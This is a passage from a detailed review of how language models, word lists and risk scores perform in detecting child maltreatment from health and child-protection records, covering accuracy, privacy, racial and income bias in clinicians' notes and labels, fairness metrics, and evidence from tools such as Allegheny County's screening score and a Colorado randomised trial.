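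The categories with poor results may better indicate how well a word list would detect maltreatment than the categories with good results. Words such as "hit", "burn" and "fall" depend on context, as "acid" does, whereas "methamphetamine" means the same thing in nearly every file. Hallucinogens and inhalants were also rare, which lowered precision further, and abuse is similarly rare in routine child health notes.

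The model also missed some cases despite its high precision. Perron and colleagues ran it twice on about 15,000 records, and its answer on stimulants changed in 7.9% of them. Since 99% of its stimulant flags were correct, most of those changes must be real cases that one run found and the other missed. The researchers looked for missed cases in 100 files where the model had found no substance problem at all, but that check cannot show how often it flagged a parent's drinking and missed amphetamine use in the same file.

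The model had to support each answer with quotations from the file. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the quotations relevant. The researchers reported that 92.8% matched the source word for word and that the rest were slight paraphrases. Quotations have an advantage over a score alone because a nurse can check them in seconds and software can reject any that do not appear in the file.

In *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (2025), small models that reason before answering reached an accuracy that once required much larger ones. According to Perron and colleagues, agreement was almost perfect for substance problems, opioids and firearms but lower for domestic violence. Domestic violence may appear only as an account of a quarrel, which is harder to classify than an explicit mention of a gun.

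A study of police reports, *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, found language models most useful for filtering out reports with no sign of a problem. A small model with custom instructions had F1 scores of 0.58 for mental health and 0.75 for homelessness, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 0.70 and 0.71 with the researchers' standard instructions. An earlier study of substance problems in child protection files reported F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.95, so results for one type of record and question do not reliably predict results for another.

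Comparisons with human reviewers need care. Lukmanjaya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stoll and colleagues in which a model classified types of maltreatment 10% better than human reviewers. Perron, who worked with Stoll on the later study, describes the result as performance above the reviewers' level of agreement with each other. If two reviewers agree on 80% of files and a model matches the final answer in 90%, the model is more consistent with that answer than the reviewers are with each other, but it has not necessarily detected anything they missed.

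Judging a family's progress seems to be harder still. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families' cases open for too long. They used Llama 3.1, another model that runs locally, to find the case notes relevant to each family's goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger.

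The tools could help track whether work on a case was progressing, but failed where the direction of a case depended on a social worker's discretion, which is where caseworkers would have wanted help most. A model can find every note about an anger-management course, but that doesn't establish whether the father has changed or is just being polite until the case closes. Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and a current one might do better, but it would still have only the caseworker's notes to work from.

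### Local models and seven steps

Privacy largely determines which models researchers can use. The University of Michigan holds more than 1.3 million child protection documents. *Small, Local, and Agentic*, an article from MIDAS at the university, rules out sending them to an outside company's model. A local model avoids this transfer and costs nothing per document, but it is usually weaker than the best commercial models.

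Running a model locally does not by itself make it safe. Lukmanjaya and colleagues warn that downloaded software may contain malicious code that leaks files, and recommend running it offline in a virtual machine, a sealed-off environment within a computer. They propose seven steps for research on maltreatment narratives:

1. Agree on governance with the agencies, ethics committees and, where relevant, Indigenous communities.
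2. Vet the researchers.
3. Remove identifying details from the text.
4. Give limited access within the child protection agency, and log it.
5. Test simple methods, such as word rules, on a small scale.
6. Apply language models or other opaque methods to the full data.
7. Have two or three experts check a random sample of the results and measure how well they agree.

Nobody has yet shown that following the framework produces better results, and the researchers call for an evaluation. Some of the steps are still sensible. For example, a hospital may not need a language model if a word list finds 95% of the relevant files, but it would not find this out without step five. Step seven is stricter than much current practice, including that of the substance study, which relied on one reviewer.

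In South Carolina, staff often referred to services by name, including a local child advocacy centre. Hanson and colleagues point out that software that removes all names in step three would also delete these, losing some of the clearest evidence in the file. Developers need a list of local services to keep, which again makes the program harder to use elsewhere.

### Missing, late and wrong notes

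Better language models should eliminate most of the errors illustrated by the invented sentences above. They can identify when a mother is describing her own childhood, detect an unanswered question on a form, and link a suspicion to the letter that resolved it, if both are in the file. That would be a large improvement for summaries meant to save doctors time.

The gain is smaller if the aim is to find maltreated children, because recall has two parts:

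recall = share of maltreated children with evidence in their notes × share of that evidence the program finds

Suppose the notes contain evidence for 40% of maltreated children and the program identifies 90% of those children. Its recall is 36%, and a perfect program would raise that only to 40%. If staff recorded evidence for 60% of maltreated children, the same program would reach 54%. Nobody knows the true shares, but the Dutch clinicians' reluctance to register suspicions suggests that the share of maltreated children with evidence in their notes is low.

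A well-designed program can at least avoid making up details missing from the notes. In the substance study, Perron and colleagues checked 100 files in which the model had found a substance problem but named no substance. In 92 of them, the caseworker had written only a general term such as "drug use". The model was right to leave the answer blank in those files, and a better model could not have named the substance either.

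Notes can also come too late, when someone already suspects maltreatment. *Identifying Children at Risk for Maltreatment Using Emergency Medical Services' Data* (2022) linked ambulance records to maltreatment reports, an outcome from outside those records. The terms associated with a report included "sexual", "abuse" and references to crime or the police. An ambulance crew that writes "abuse" probably suspects it already, and may well make the report itself. Other predictors, such as developmental delay or swallowing something harmful, are more promising as early signs.

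The Amsterdam model needs to be tested using only notes written before anyone suspected maltreatment, but finding when suspicion began by hand in thousands of files would take months. Unlike a word list, a language model could propose the date of the first sign of suspicion in each file, and people could check a sample. This would show how early the warning signs appear, though it would not make the model's warnings any earlier.

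Wrong notes may be the most dangerous, because a better program reproduces them more faithfully. Suppose a mother says that an older boy at nursery hits her son, and a nurse mistakenly writes "is hit by older brother at home". A colleague copies the sentence into a referral, and the hospital copies the referral into its own file. A program then finds three references to violence at home and no contradiction. Because it has processed all three correctly, the only way to find the mistake is to ask the mother again.

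## Who is suspected and how families are written about

Any family's health record can contain a mistake, such as a nurse mishearing the mother, but some errors affect certain families more than others. A model trained on these records can learn those errors as if they were facts about risk. Most of the evidence comes from American hospitals, where researchers can compare children with similar injuries and see which ones doctors tested for abuse and which they reported.

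### Which injured children doctors test and report

*Racial Differences in the Evaluation of Pediatric Fractures for Physical Abuse* (Lane, Rubin and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the charts of 388 children under three admitted to one city hospital with a broken skull or long bone. It excluded fractures with an obvious explanation, such as a car crash or a bone disease, and cases where the abuser had confessed. Staff reported suspected abuse for 52.9% of the minority children and 22.5% of the white children.

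Some of that difference was probably justified, since experts judged the injury abusive in 27.6% of the minority children and 12.5% of the white ones. But among children aged one or over, staff were more likely to report the minority children and to order skeletal surveys for them (whole-body X-rays that can reveal hidden fractures), even after the researchers allowed for insurance and the experts' verdict. When the injury was accidental, staff were more than three times as likely to report a minority child of that age as a white one.

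Income seems to matter at least as much as race. *Disparities in the evaluation and diagnosis of abuse among infants* (Wood, Hall and colleagues) covers infants with head injuries at 39 children's hospitals between 2004 and 2008. The table shows the share who had a skeletal survey, adjusted for age, injury type and injury severity.

| | Public or no insurance | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 53% |
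| Black | 85% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 72% | 55% |

Racial and ethnic differences in suspected abuse depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment*, used national discharge data representing about 634,000 injured children, 2.1% of whom had a code for suspected abuse. The odds of such a code were 1.75 times as high for Black children as for white children. After adjustment for age, severity, insurance, neighbourhood income and type of hospital, the ratio fell to 1.10. For Hispanic children, it fell from 1.11 to 0.71. The odds for privately insured children were a third of those for children on Medicaid.

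Black families may still face substantial extra suspicion despite the drop to 1.10. If doctors suspect Medicaid families too readily, and Black families are more often on Medicaid, the adjustment removes that suspicion from the figure for race even though Black families still face it.

Such gaps also appear outside the United States. In Israel, *Identification of Potential Abuse in Young Children with a Hand Fracture* found that among children with this injury, Arab children were twice as likely as Jewish children to be identified as abused.

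### Higher risk or biased suspicion

*An exploratory study of addressing bias for child abuse teams* describes two explanations for the American disparities. Black children may face more risk factors for maltreatment, such as economic insecurity, or racism may lead clinicians and agencies to suspect their families more. Both can be true. A model that flags more children in one group may be right to do so if the risk differs, but if only the suspicion differs, the model reproduces the bias of clinicians and agencies.

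One way to tell them apart is to look at the test results. If doctors test one group on weaker evidence, a smaller share of that group's tests should reveal abuse. Wood and colleagues found this pattern among infants who had a skeletal survey. Doctors diagnosed abuse in 61% of the white infants, 51% of the Black infants and 53% of the Hispanic infants. The diagnosis is also a judgement, but bias against Black families would raise their figure, which makes the lower figure more striking.

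Still, this comparison can mislead. Suppose doctors test every infant whose risk of abuse seems to exceed 30%. If most of the white infants above that line have obvious injuries and most of the Black infants are borderline cases, doctors will find abuse in a larger share of the white infants they test, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone.

More recent data are less clear. *Racial and ethnic disparities in diagnostic imaging for child physical abuse* (Abdoo, Puls and colleagues, 2024) covered 49 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019. One outcome was rib fractures, because finding a fracture depends less on a doctor's opinion of the family than diagnosing abuse does. Black and white infants with head injuries were equally likely to have a skeletal survey, and the Black infants who had one were more likely to have a rib fracture (odds ratio 1.57). If anything, doctors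 were testing Black infants on stronger evidence. Among children with broken limbs, the odds of a survey were 17% higher for Black children and 41% lower for Hispanic children than for white children, but the rate of rib fractures did not differ by race. The researchers found no consistent pattern of racial disparity.

Hymel, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities and Bias in the Evaluation and Reporting*, studied 500 young children with head injuries in intensive care at 18 sites. Doctors evaluated and reported minority children for abuse more often than other children. This difference appeared almost exclusively among children at low risk, so a higher risk of abuse among minority children does not explain it well. Among children whose estimated probability of abuse was 25% or less, the odds of an evaluation were 4.1 times as high for minority children and the odds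 of a report were 2.8 times as high.

The disparity was significant at only two of the 18 sites. Sites averaged 28 patients, so the study could easily have missed moderate disparities at the others. But if hospitals do differ this much, a model trained at one of those two sites would learn a bias that a model trained elsewhere might not.

Substantiation rates give some evidence against widespread over-reporting of Black children. If doctors often reported Black children on weak evidence, child protection services should substantiate a smaller share of those reports. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals*, which covers American reports from 2014 to 2023, found that the adjusted odds of substantiation were 14% higher for Black than for white children. However, child protection services may share the doctors' biases, in which case substantiation is weak evidence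 that the reports were justified.

### The same injury in a different family

An experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers can change the description of the family while keeping the injury the same. Keenan, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived social risk in medical decision-making for physical child abuse*, collected 730 consultation notes from 32 American specialists in child abuse and rewrote 102 of them, making favourable social details unfavourable or the reverse. For example, a mother with a job at a convenience store, no support and a history of depression might become an accountant with a helpful relative and no mention of depression. The researchers did not change the injuries, the medical findings or the account of how the injury happened, and the notes did not mention race.

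The diagnosis changed in 40% of the rewritten cases. In 13% of cases it switched between "probable abuse" and "probable not abuse", and in the other changed cases it moved into or out of "indeterminate".

The social details probably did not cause all of these changes, because specialists also disagree about identical notes. When a second specialist assessed the original text, the diagnosis changed in 11% of the probable abuse cases and 23% of the others. That leaves an effect of very roughly 17 to 29 percentage points. The researchers also excluded cases in which the original specialist was more than 90% certain, so the effect on clear-cut cases is probably smaller.

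The experiment does not establish which diagnosis was right. Some of the details, such as violence between partners, are real risk factors, and a doctor who ignored them would miss abused children. But it is hard to see why a mother's job should change the explanation of a fracture this often.

In the original notes, the specialists rated the risk highest for poor families, even after the researchers adjusted for documented risk factors and for positive and negative remarks about the family. The adjusted rating was somewhat higher for poor white families than for poor minority families, so racial bias cannot account for all of this pattern.

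The finding is directly relevant to the Texas model because its labels came from a child abuse team. If social details influenced that team's verdicts too, they affected both the notes and the labels, and a model would score better by reproducing that influence.

### Doubt and stigma in clinical notes

Clinicians also write about Black and white families differently. Dadwani, Wesevich and colleagues, in *Use of Stigmatizing Language in Pediatric Clinician Notes*, searched 79,475 paediatric notes from one American medical centre for eleven stigmatising terms. They found at least one term in 6.2% of the notes, and the odds were 35% higher for Black patients than for white patients. The gap grew with age, from half a percentage point at age one, with a confidence interval that included zero, to three points at 16. The evidence of a racial gap is therefore weakest for the young children whom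 most abuse models are meant to protect.

Notes about the mother may matter more at that age. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, studied 18,646 patients admitted to give birth. The notes of Black patients had 22% higher odds of containing stigmatising language than those of white patients, and the notes of Hispanic patients had 10% lower odds of containing positive language. Two of the researchers, Maxim Topaz and Kenrick Cato, also worked on the New York abuse models.

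Language that casts doubt on someone's account may be the most relevant to abuse cases. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes about adults for terms such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", which means a patient who gives an unreliable account. A language model checked whether each term expressed doubt in context, since "insists on seeing a cardiologist", for example, describes a demand. Notes about Black patients had 29% higher odds of undermining the patient's credibility and 18% lower odds of supporting it.

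Only 0.82% of the notes contained such doubt. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* reports a figure of 71.0% for hospital admission notes, and also reports more doubt in notes about Black patients. The two studies must have used very different definitions. Beach and colleagues left out quotation marks and phrases that merely attribute a statement to the patient, because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt.

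Developers cannot simply delete expressions of doubt from clinicians' notes, because a parent's story that does not fit the injury is important evidence of abuse. Bias arises when clinicians believe one father and doubt another who tells the same story. Explicit doubt is rare, and tf-idf gives rare words more weight, so a few of these phrases could noticeably change a child's score.

A structured form does not necessarily prevent this. Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, studied 5,121 mental health visits to a paediatric emergency department where staff could use a questionnaire to assess the risk of aggression. Staff used it equally often for all groups, but the odds of a high-risk flag were four times as high for Black youths as for white youths with similar answers. The Amsterdam label was also a box that staff ticked at their own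 discretion.

### Recovering race from notes that do not mention it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, showed that deleting race from the data does not work well as a remedy for bias. They used nursing notes on about 58,000 patients, mostly adults but also newborns in intensive care, from a hospital in Boston and one in New York. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and from the New York notes also neighbourhoods and area codes that indicated race, then trained models to distinguish Black patients from white patients.

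The best model for predicting patients' race from clinical notes had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. For the newborns, the figures were 0.81 and 0.71. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston figure only to 0.73. Forty-two doctors who each read ten of the notes identified race correctly 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers a complete guess. A clinician who checks a model's most important words is therefore unlikely to notice that some of them indicate race.

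Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others depended on what nurses saw or chose to write. "Bruising" and "rash" pointed to a white patient, although nothing suggests that white patients should bruise more. The researchers suspect that nurses miss skin damage on darker skin. If so, a model that relies on recorded bruises would miss more abused Black children. In one test, a language model changed its prediction from Black to white after the researchers added a remark calling the family "loving and caring".

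Adam and colleagues also simulated the effect of biased labels. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients, assigned a condition to half of them at random, and made treatment less likely for the Black patients who had it. A model trained on the condition and the redacted notes reproduced part of this bias. A treatment gap of ten percentage points led to a gap of three points in the model's recommendations, and a treatment gap of 30 points led to a gap of nearly ten.

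The model reproduced only about a third of the bias in the simulated decisions, which is mildly reassuring. But the notes contained no sign of those decisions, so the model could reproduce the bias only by inferring race. In real abuse records, clinicians write down their suspicions, so a model can learn a biased suspicion directly from the notes.

### Birth country, clinic and "employment"

The Amsterdam model's inputs included birth countries, so it did not have to infer a family's origins. If staff were quicker to tick the box for suspected maltreatment when parents came from a certain country, the model could learn the same bias.

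Amrit and colleagues attribute most of the link between birth country and label to small numbers, but small numbers can also distort a model's predictions. If three of the twelve children from one country have a tick, their rate is 25%, five times the average, which could easily be chance. A model might still raise the score of the next child from that country. A random forest would probably seldom use such a rare feature, so the effect on most children may be slight.

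Even without birth country, a model can use words in the notes as a rough substitute for migration background. When the researchers grouped the children by the vocabulary in their notes, one group of 1,028 stood out for words about speaking Dutch and for "vve", the Dutch abbreviation for preschool programmes aimed at children at risk of falling behind.

The child's usual clinic partly reflects the neighbourhood, as the deprivation index does in New York, and partly the habits of the staff. If the nurses at one clinic tick the box readily, every child who goes there may get a higher score. Note length can also vary for reasons unrelated to abuse. A visit with an interpreter might produce a long note because there was more to explain, or a short one because there was less time to talk.

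In Texas, a physician chose the model's 88 phrases, including "employment". Specialists may treat a caregiver's job as a good sign, and Keenan and colleagues classed it as a positive cue. When Annapragada and colleagues disabled the phrase, accuracy in the worst test group rose from 0.70 to 0.72, a difference of about two children. Because the phrase may stand for income and adds so little, it is a good candidate for removal. Removing such terms from the bag-of-words model is harder, because that model can use any word about jobs, housing or insurance.

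### Families who come often and families who stay away

Staff can only become suspicious of families they see. Suppose a nurse has a 3% chance at each visit of noticing that a child is being maltreated, and a 0.2% chance of wrongly suspecting a family in which nothing is wrong. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one suspicion after n visits is

1 − (1 − chance per visit)ⁿ

| Visits | Maltreated child, suspected | Other child, wrongly suspected |
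|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 1% |
| 15 | 37% | 3% |
| 25 | 53% | 5% |

A maltreated child with 25 visits is almost four times as likely to get a label as one with five, although the maltreatment is the same. A model trained on these labels will learn that frequent visits predict abuse. Poorer health, an anxious parent or a nurse's request to come back can all lead to more visits, and would then raise the child's score.

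Records from public services make this bias worse, because they cover families who rely on those services and often miss families who can pay for private help. The New Zealand model, for example, could only score children whose families had received benefits.

A model may instead miss maltreatment in families who stay away from health care. Their almost empty files give it few words to count, as with the six abused babies in the Texas error review, and short notes point towards low risk. Fear can also keep information out of a file, as mothers told Landau and colleagues in interviews.

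Missed appointments can also count against a family if someone records them. One of the Amsterdam vocabulary groups, with 1,040 children, was about making and missing appointments, and Keenan and colleagues classed missed check-ups as a negative cue. A family that misses visits may therefore look riskier if a conscientious nurse phones three times and records each call than if nobody follows up.

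### Equal maltreatment, unequal ticks

A common check of whether a model treats groups alike compares its recall and false positive rate between them. Equal rates can still hide serious unfairness, because researchers usually have only the label to check against.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 children, 100 of whom are maltreated. In group B, staff tick the box for suspected maltreatment for 30 of the maltreated children and for nobody else. In group A, they tick it for 60 children. The extra 30 ticks could be correct, because staff recognise maltreatment more often in group A, or wrong, because staff are too suspicious of its families.

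Suppose that in both groups the model flags 80% of the ticked children, 20% of the maltreated children without a tick, and enough other unticked children to bring the false positive rate, measured against the label, to 5%.

| | Group B | Group A, extra ticks correct | Group A, extra ticks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked children flagged | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Unticked children flagged | 49 of 970 (5%) | 47 of 940 (5%) | 47 of 940 (5%) |
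| Maltreated children flagged | 38 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Other children flagged | 35 of 900 | 39 of 900 | 57 of 900 |

The model passes the check in both versions of group A, since its recall and false positive rate against the label match those in group B. But if the extra ticks are correct, the model misses 62 maltreated children in group B and 44 in group A. If they are wrong, it finds the same number of maltreated children in both groups but wrongly flags 57 children in group A and 35 in group B.

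In one case the model fails to protect children in group B, and in the other it burdens innocent families in group A. The figures measured against the label are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about the ticks, such as a blind file review.

### Equal precision or equal error rates

Even with a perfect label, a model usually cannot be equally fair by every measure. The formula for precision can be rearranged in terms of odds:

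precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate, the first factor on the right is the same for both, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher precision. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a model that makes no false positives.

The Amsterdam ensemble had a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 18%. At those rates, its precision, the share of flagged children who carry the label, would be about 20% in a group where 5% of children are labelled and 35% in a group where 10% are. To lower the second group's precision to 20% without changing its recall, the model would have to flag 38% of that group's unlabelled children instead of 18%.

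The fracture study by Lane and colleagues illustrates this. If staff had reported every child whose injury the experts judged abusive, they would also have reported 11% of the white children with accidental injuries and 35% of the minority children with such injuries. About 56% of the reports on white children and 52% of those on minority children would then have been correct. The reports would have been almost equally precise for both groups, even though innocent minority families were about three times as likely to be reported as innocent white families.

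Precision matters most to a nurse deciding whether a warning is worth following up. For families, the error rates matter more, because they measure how often a maltreated child is missed and how often an innocent parent is suspected. Since a model cannot in general equalise all of these measures across groups of families, its developers should choose openly which differences to accept.

They should also be careful about correcting differences that exist only in the label. In the example above, precision against the label is 51% in group A and 33% in group B. A developer might raise the threshold for group B to close that gap. If the extra ticks in group A were correct, the model would then miss even more maltreated children in group B, where it already misses the most.

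### Which models report results by group

Amrit and colleagues report no results by group for Amsterdam, although their data included gender, birth country and clinic. Annapragada and colleagues report none by race or income for Texas. The New York follow-up reports precision, but not recall, for more and less deprived neighbourhoods, and has no results by race.

A basic check in Amsterdam would have been feasible. If 110 of the 332 labelled test children had a parent born abroad, a recall of 87% in that group would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large difference, but not a small one. The check would still measure performance only against the ticks.

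Developers could also adapt the experiment by Keenan and colleagues to test a model directly. They could take real notes, change the parents' jobs, birth country or neighbourhood but not the child's symptoms, and measure how much the score changes. They would not need to know which children were actually maltreated. A large change would be a good reason not to use the model in patient care, whatever its AUC.

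## Alerts and risk scores in use

A model affects children only if somebody acts on its output. No published trial shows how clinicians respond to any of the note-based models described so far, so the evidence comes from two other kinds of system. Some hospitals use alerts that apply fixed rules to the health record, and several child protection agencies use risk scores calculated mainly from records of families' past contact with public services.

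| System | Data | Output | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments in Wisconsin and New York | Health records | Rule-based alert | Introduced in 2019; running when the study ended in 2020 |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Agency, court, jail and behavioural health data | Score from 1 to 20 | In use since August 2016 |
| Larimer County, Colorado | Child welfare and social services data | Score from 1 to 20 | In use in 2024, after a trial |
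| Denmark | National administrative registers | Score from 1 to 10 | Research only, as of 2024 |
| Mie prefecture, Japan | Child protection records | Percentage | In use before a child's death in 2023 |
| Japan, national tool | Child protection records | Score from 0 to 100 | Shelved in 2025 |

### Alerts in two hospital groups

Many children who die of abuse had previously seen a doctor for an injury that nobody recognised as abusive. A children's trauma centre in Pittsburgh introduced an alert for such injuries in late 2015, and general emergency departments there followed in 2017. *Disseminating child abuse clinical decision support among commercial electronic health records* (Feldstein, Barata and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when two other hospital groups, the University of Wisconsin and Northwell Health in New York, built their own versions.

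These alerts do not use machine learning. Any of the following could set one off:

- a positive answer on a five-question screen, which covers matters such as a delay in seeking care or an injury that does not fit the story
- a reason for the visit that is associated with abuse, such as a bruise on a baby
- an order for certain X-rays
- in Wisconsin only, certain diagnosis codes

The software then directed the doctor to an "order set", a ready-made list of recommended tests, and helped with reporting the case. A doctor who orders a skeletal survey usually suspects abuse already, so an alert at that point can prompt the remaining tests but is unlikely to raise a new suspicion.

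| | Wisconsin, before | Wisconsin, after | Northwell, before | Northwell, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children seen | 8,159 | 11,397 | about 46,900 | about 47,950 |
| Set off an alert | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Reported to child protection services | 0.6% | 0.9% | unknown | 0.3% |
| Recommended testing complete, or rightly judged unnecessary | 80% | 75% | 33% | 50% |

The "before" figures for alerts are hypothetical and leave out the five-question screen, which did not exist yet. The last row covers only young children with particular injuries, with between 52 and 124 children in each column.

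In Wisconsin, the rise in reporting amounts to about 33 more reports in a year than the old rate would have produced, but testing did not improve. The rise is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03), but the alert may not have caused all of it, because the hospital's arrangements for consulting an abuse specialist changed at about the same time. Feldstein and colleagues don't say how many of the additional reports proved justified.

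At Northwell, complete testing rose from a third of cases to half. The researchers report a p-value of 0.09, but a standard comparison of their counts gives about 0.01, so the increase is probably not due to chance. The order set accounts for much of the increase, since doctors used it 23 times and tested completely in 22 of those cases. If all 23 belong to the group in the table, the rate of complete testing among the other children was 38%. But the doctors who chose to use the order set might have tested thoroughly anyway.

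Staff reactions differed far more than the results did. After about four months, 81% of the Wisconsin respondents wanted to keep the system, compared with 3% at Northwell. Northwell's software could not show the alert until the doctor began writing the note, and one doctor complained of noticing it only when finishing the note, after examining the child. Better software would not have resolved two other problems at Northwell: 71% of respondents disagreed with the recommended tests, which nobody had raised in the meetings beforehand, and later discussions revealed distrust of child protection services.

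### Allegheny County's hotline score

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners at the child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. They had access to hundreds of pieces of information about each family, but little time to read them and little guidance on how to use them. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to reduce this information to one number.

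In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that developers built the first version of the county's tool from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 features. The data cover past child welfare contact, courts, jail, behavioural health and other public services, but not race. The tool originally predicted both new reports and removal from home. The county later dropped new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious maltreatment. The tool now predicts court-ordered removal within two years.

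The tool scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score. The software defaults to an investigation if that score is at least 18 and a child under 16 lives in the household, and to no investigation if it is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their findings.

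Reports of physical or sexual abuse that meet the state's legal definition always lead to an investigation. The score therefore matters mainly for reports of neglect, where the facts are often less clear.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

In the tool's first months, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories and sometimes gave the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, comparing recalculated scores with those the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those where the screener had no choice.

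Screeners did pay attention to the tool. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, but for those whose correct score called for a "mandatory" investigation, it rose from 58% to 71%. Even so, screeners did not follow the displayed scores blindly:

- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of reports, compared with about 30% of other reports with the same displayed scores.
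- When the correct score called for an investigation, they were about as likely to investigate however low the displayed score was.
- When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label.

Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The 57% figure is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because some of those cases may have deserved an investigation anyway. A family wrongly scored at 18 may have belonged at 17.

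The fault was also relatively easy to catch, because the tool missed history that screeners could still see in the county's records, which they had learned to read before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. They also treat the recalculated score as correct, so their study cannot show whether screeners notice the model's own errors. If the model overestimated the risk for every family with a parent in jail, screeners who agreed with it would be counted as deciding well.

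The county's review cites a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues, who interviewed screeners about the tool. The screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the tool weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to work this out. Others felt pressure to follow the score, or did not want to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required.

### Racial disparities with and without the tool

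*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with the decisions that would have resulted from following the score alone. Investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points under the screeners' decisions, and would have differed by 20 under the score alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the finding as racial bias in the tool's decisions, which workers reduced by overriding them. A later analysis of the software fault, whose abstract is on The Talking Machines, also found much smaller disparities in people's decisions than in those of the algorithm alone.

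The main reply is that nobody proposed to let the algorithm decide alone. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call a comparison with the algorithm alone purely theoretical. They instead compare decisions on 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterward, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among the reports with the highest scores, the gap narrowed by 6 points, about two-thirds of its original size.

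Both findings can be true, because screeners with the tool may treat families more equally than the tool would alone and more equally than screeners did without it. A county deciding whether to introduce a tool needs the second comparison, between screening before and after the tool was introduced.

Two of the three researchers on the 2026 paper built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. Their analysis also compares results over time, so its findings could reflect changes other than the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using a shorter period of data, had found no significant effect on disparities. In the yearly figures, the overall gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, although the narrowing lasted among the highest-scoring reports.

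The researchers counted a case as missed if screeners did not investigate and the child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that the gap narrowed mainly because the tool led screeners to investigate more high-risk white families. Those investigations may well have protected some white children, but narrowing the gap this way does not spare innocent Black families an investigation.

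### Why hospital injuries are stronger evidence

Most of these results depend on what the agency later did. If it investigates one group of families more closely than another, it will probably also remove more of that group's children, even if both groups are equally at risk. A model trained on removals will reproduce this bias, just as a hospital model can reproduce biased suspicion. If the agency keeps working the same way, later removals will appear to confirm the model's predictions.

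Hospital injuries can reveal this kind of error, because a child with a broken arm usually goes to hospital whether or not anyone has reported the family. If the two groups had equal injury rates, the model's higher scores for one would look suspicious. The developers made such a comparison early on, and *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) charts selected hospital injuries by score.

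Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues published a fuller check in 2020, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*. Vaithianathan had also led the 2013 New Zealand study. The team linked Allegheny's child protection records to hospital records and found that children with high risk scores had more hospital visits for injuries than other children reported to child protection. They found no similar pattern for cancer, which they used as a comparison because maltreatment does not cause it.

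This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits, but it does not prove that the score measures maltreatment. Poor housing and unsafe roads also injure children, and the same families may have more contact with public services. Counting only injuries that doctors record as abuse would reintroduce the doctors' biases. The check also cannot show that using the score makes children safer, which requires an experiment.

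### The Colorado trial

The best such experiment is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; latest version February 2026), a randomised trial in Colorado. Allegheny County's review identifies the site as Larimer County, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly assigned each household to have its risk score shown to the team or hidden. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment. The trial included 4,681 children.

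The tool resembles Allegheny's. It predicts removal within two years, with an AUC of 0.76, and gives a score from 1 to 20. It relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and does not use the new allegation. Teams were free to disregard the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

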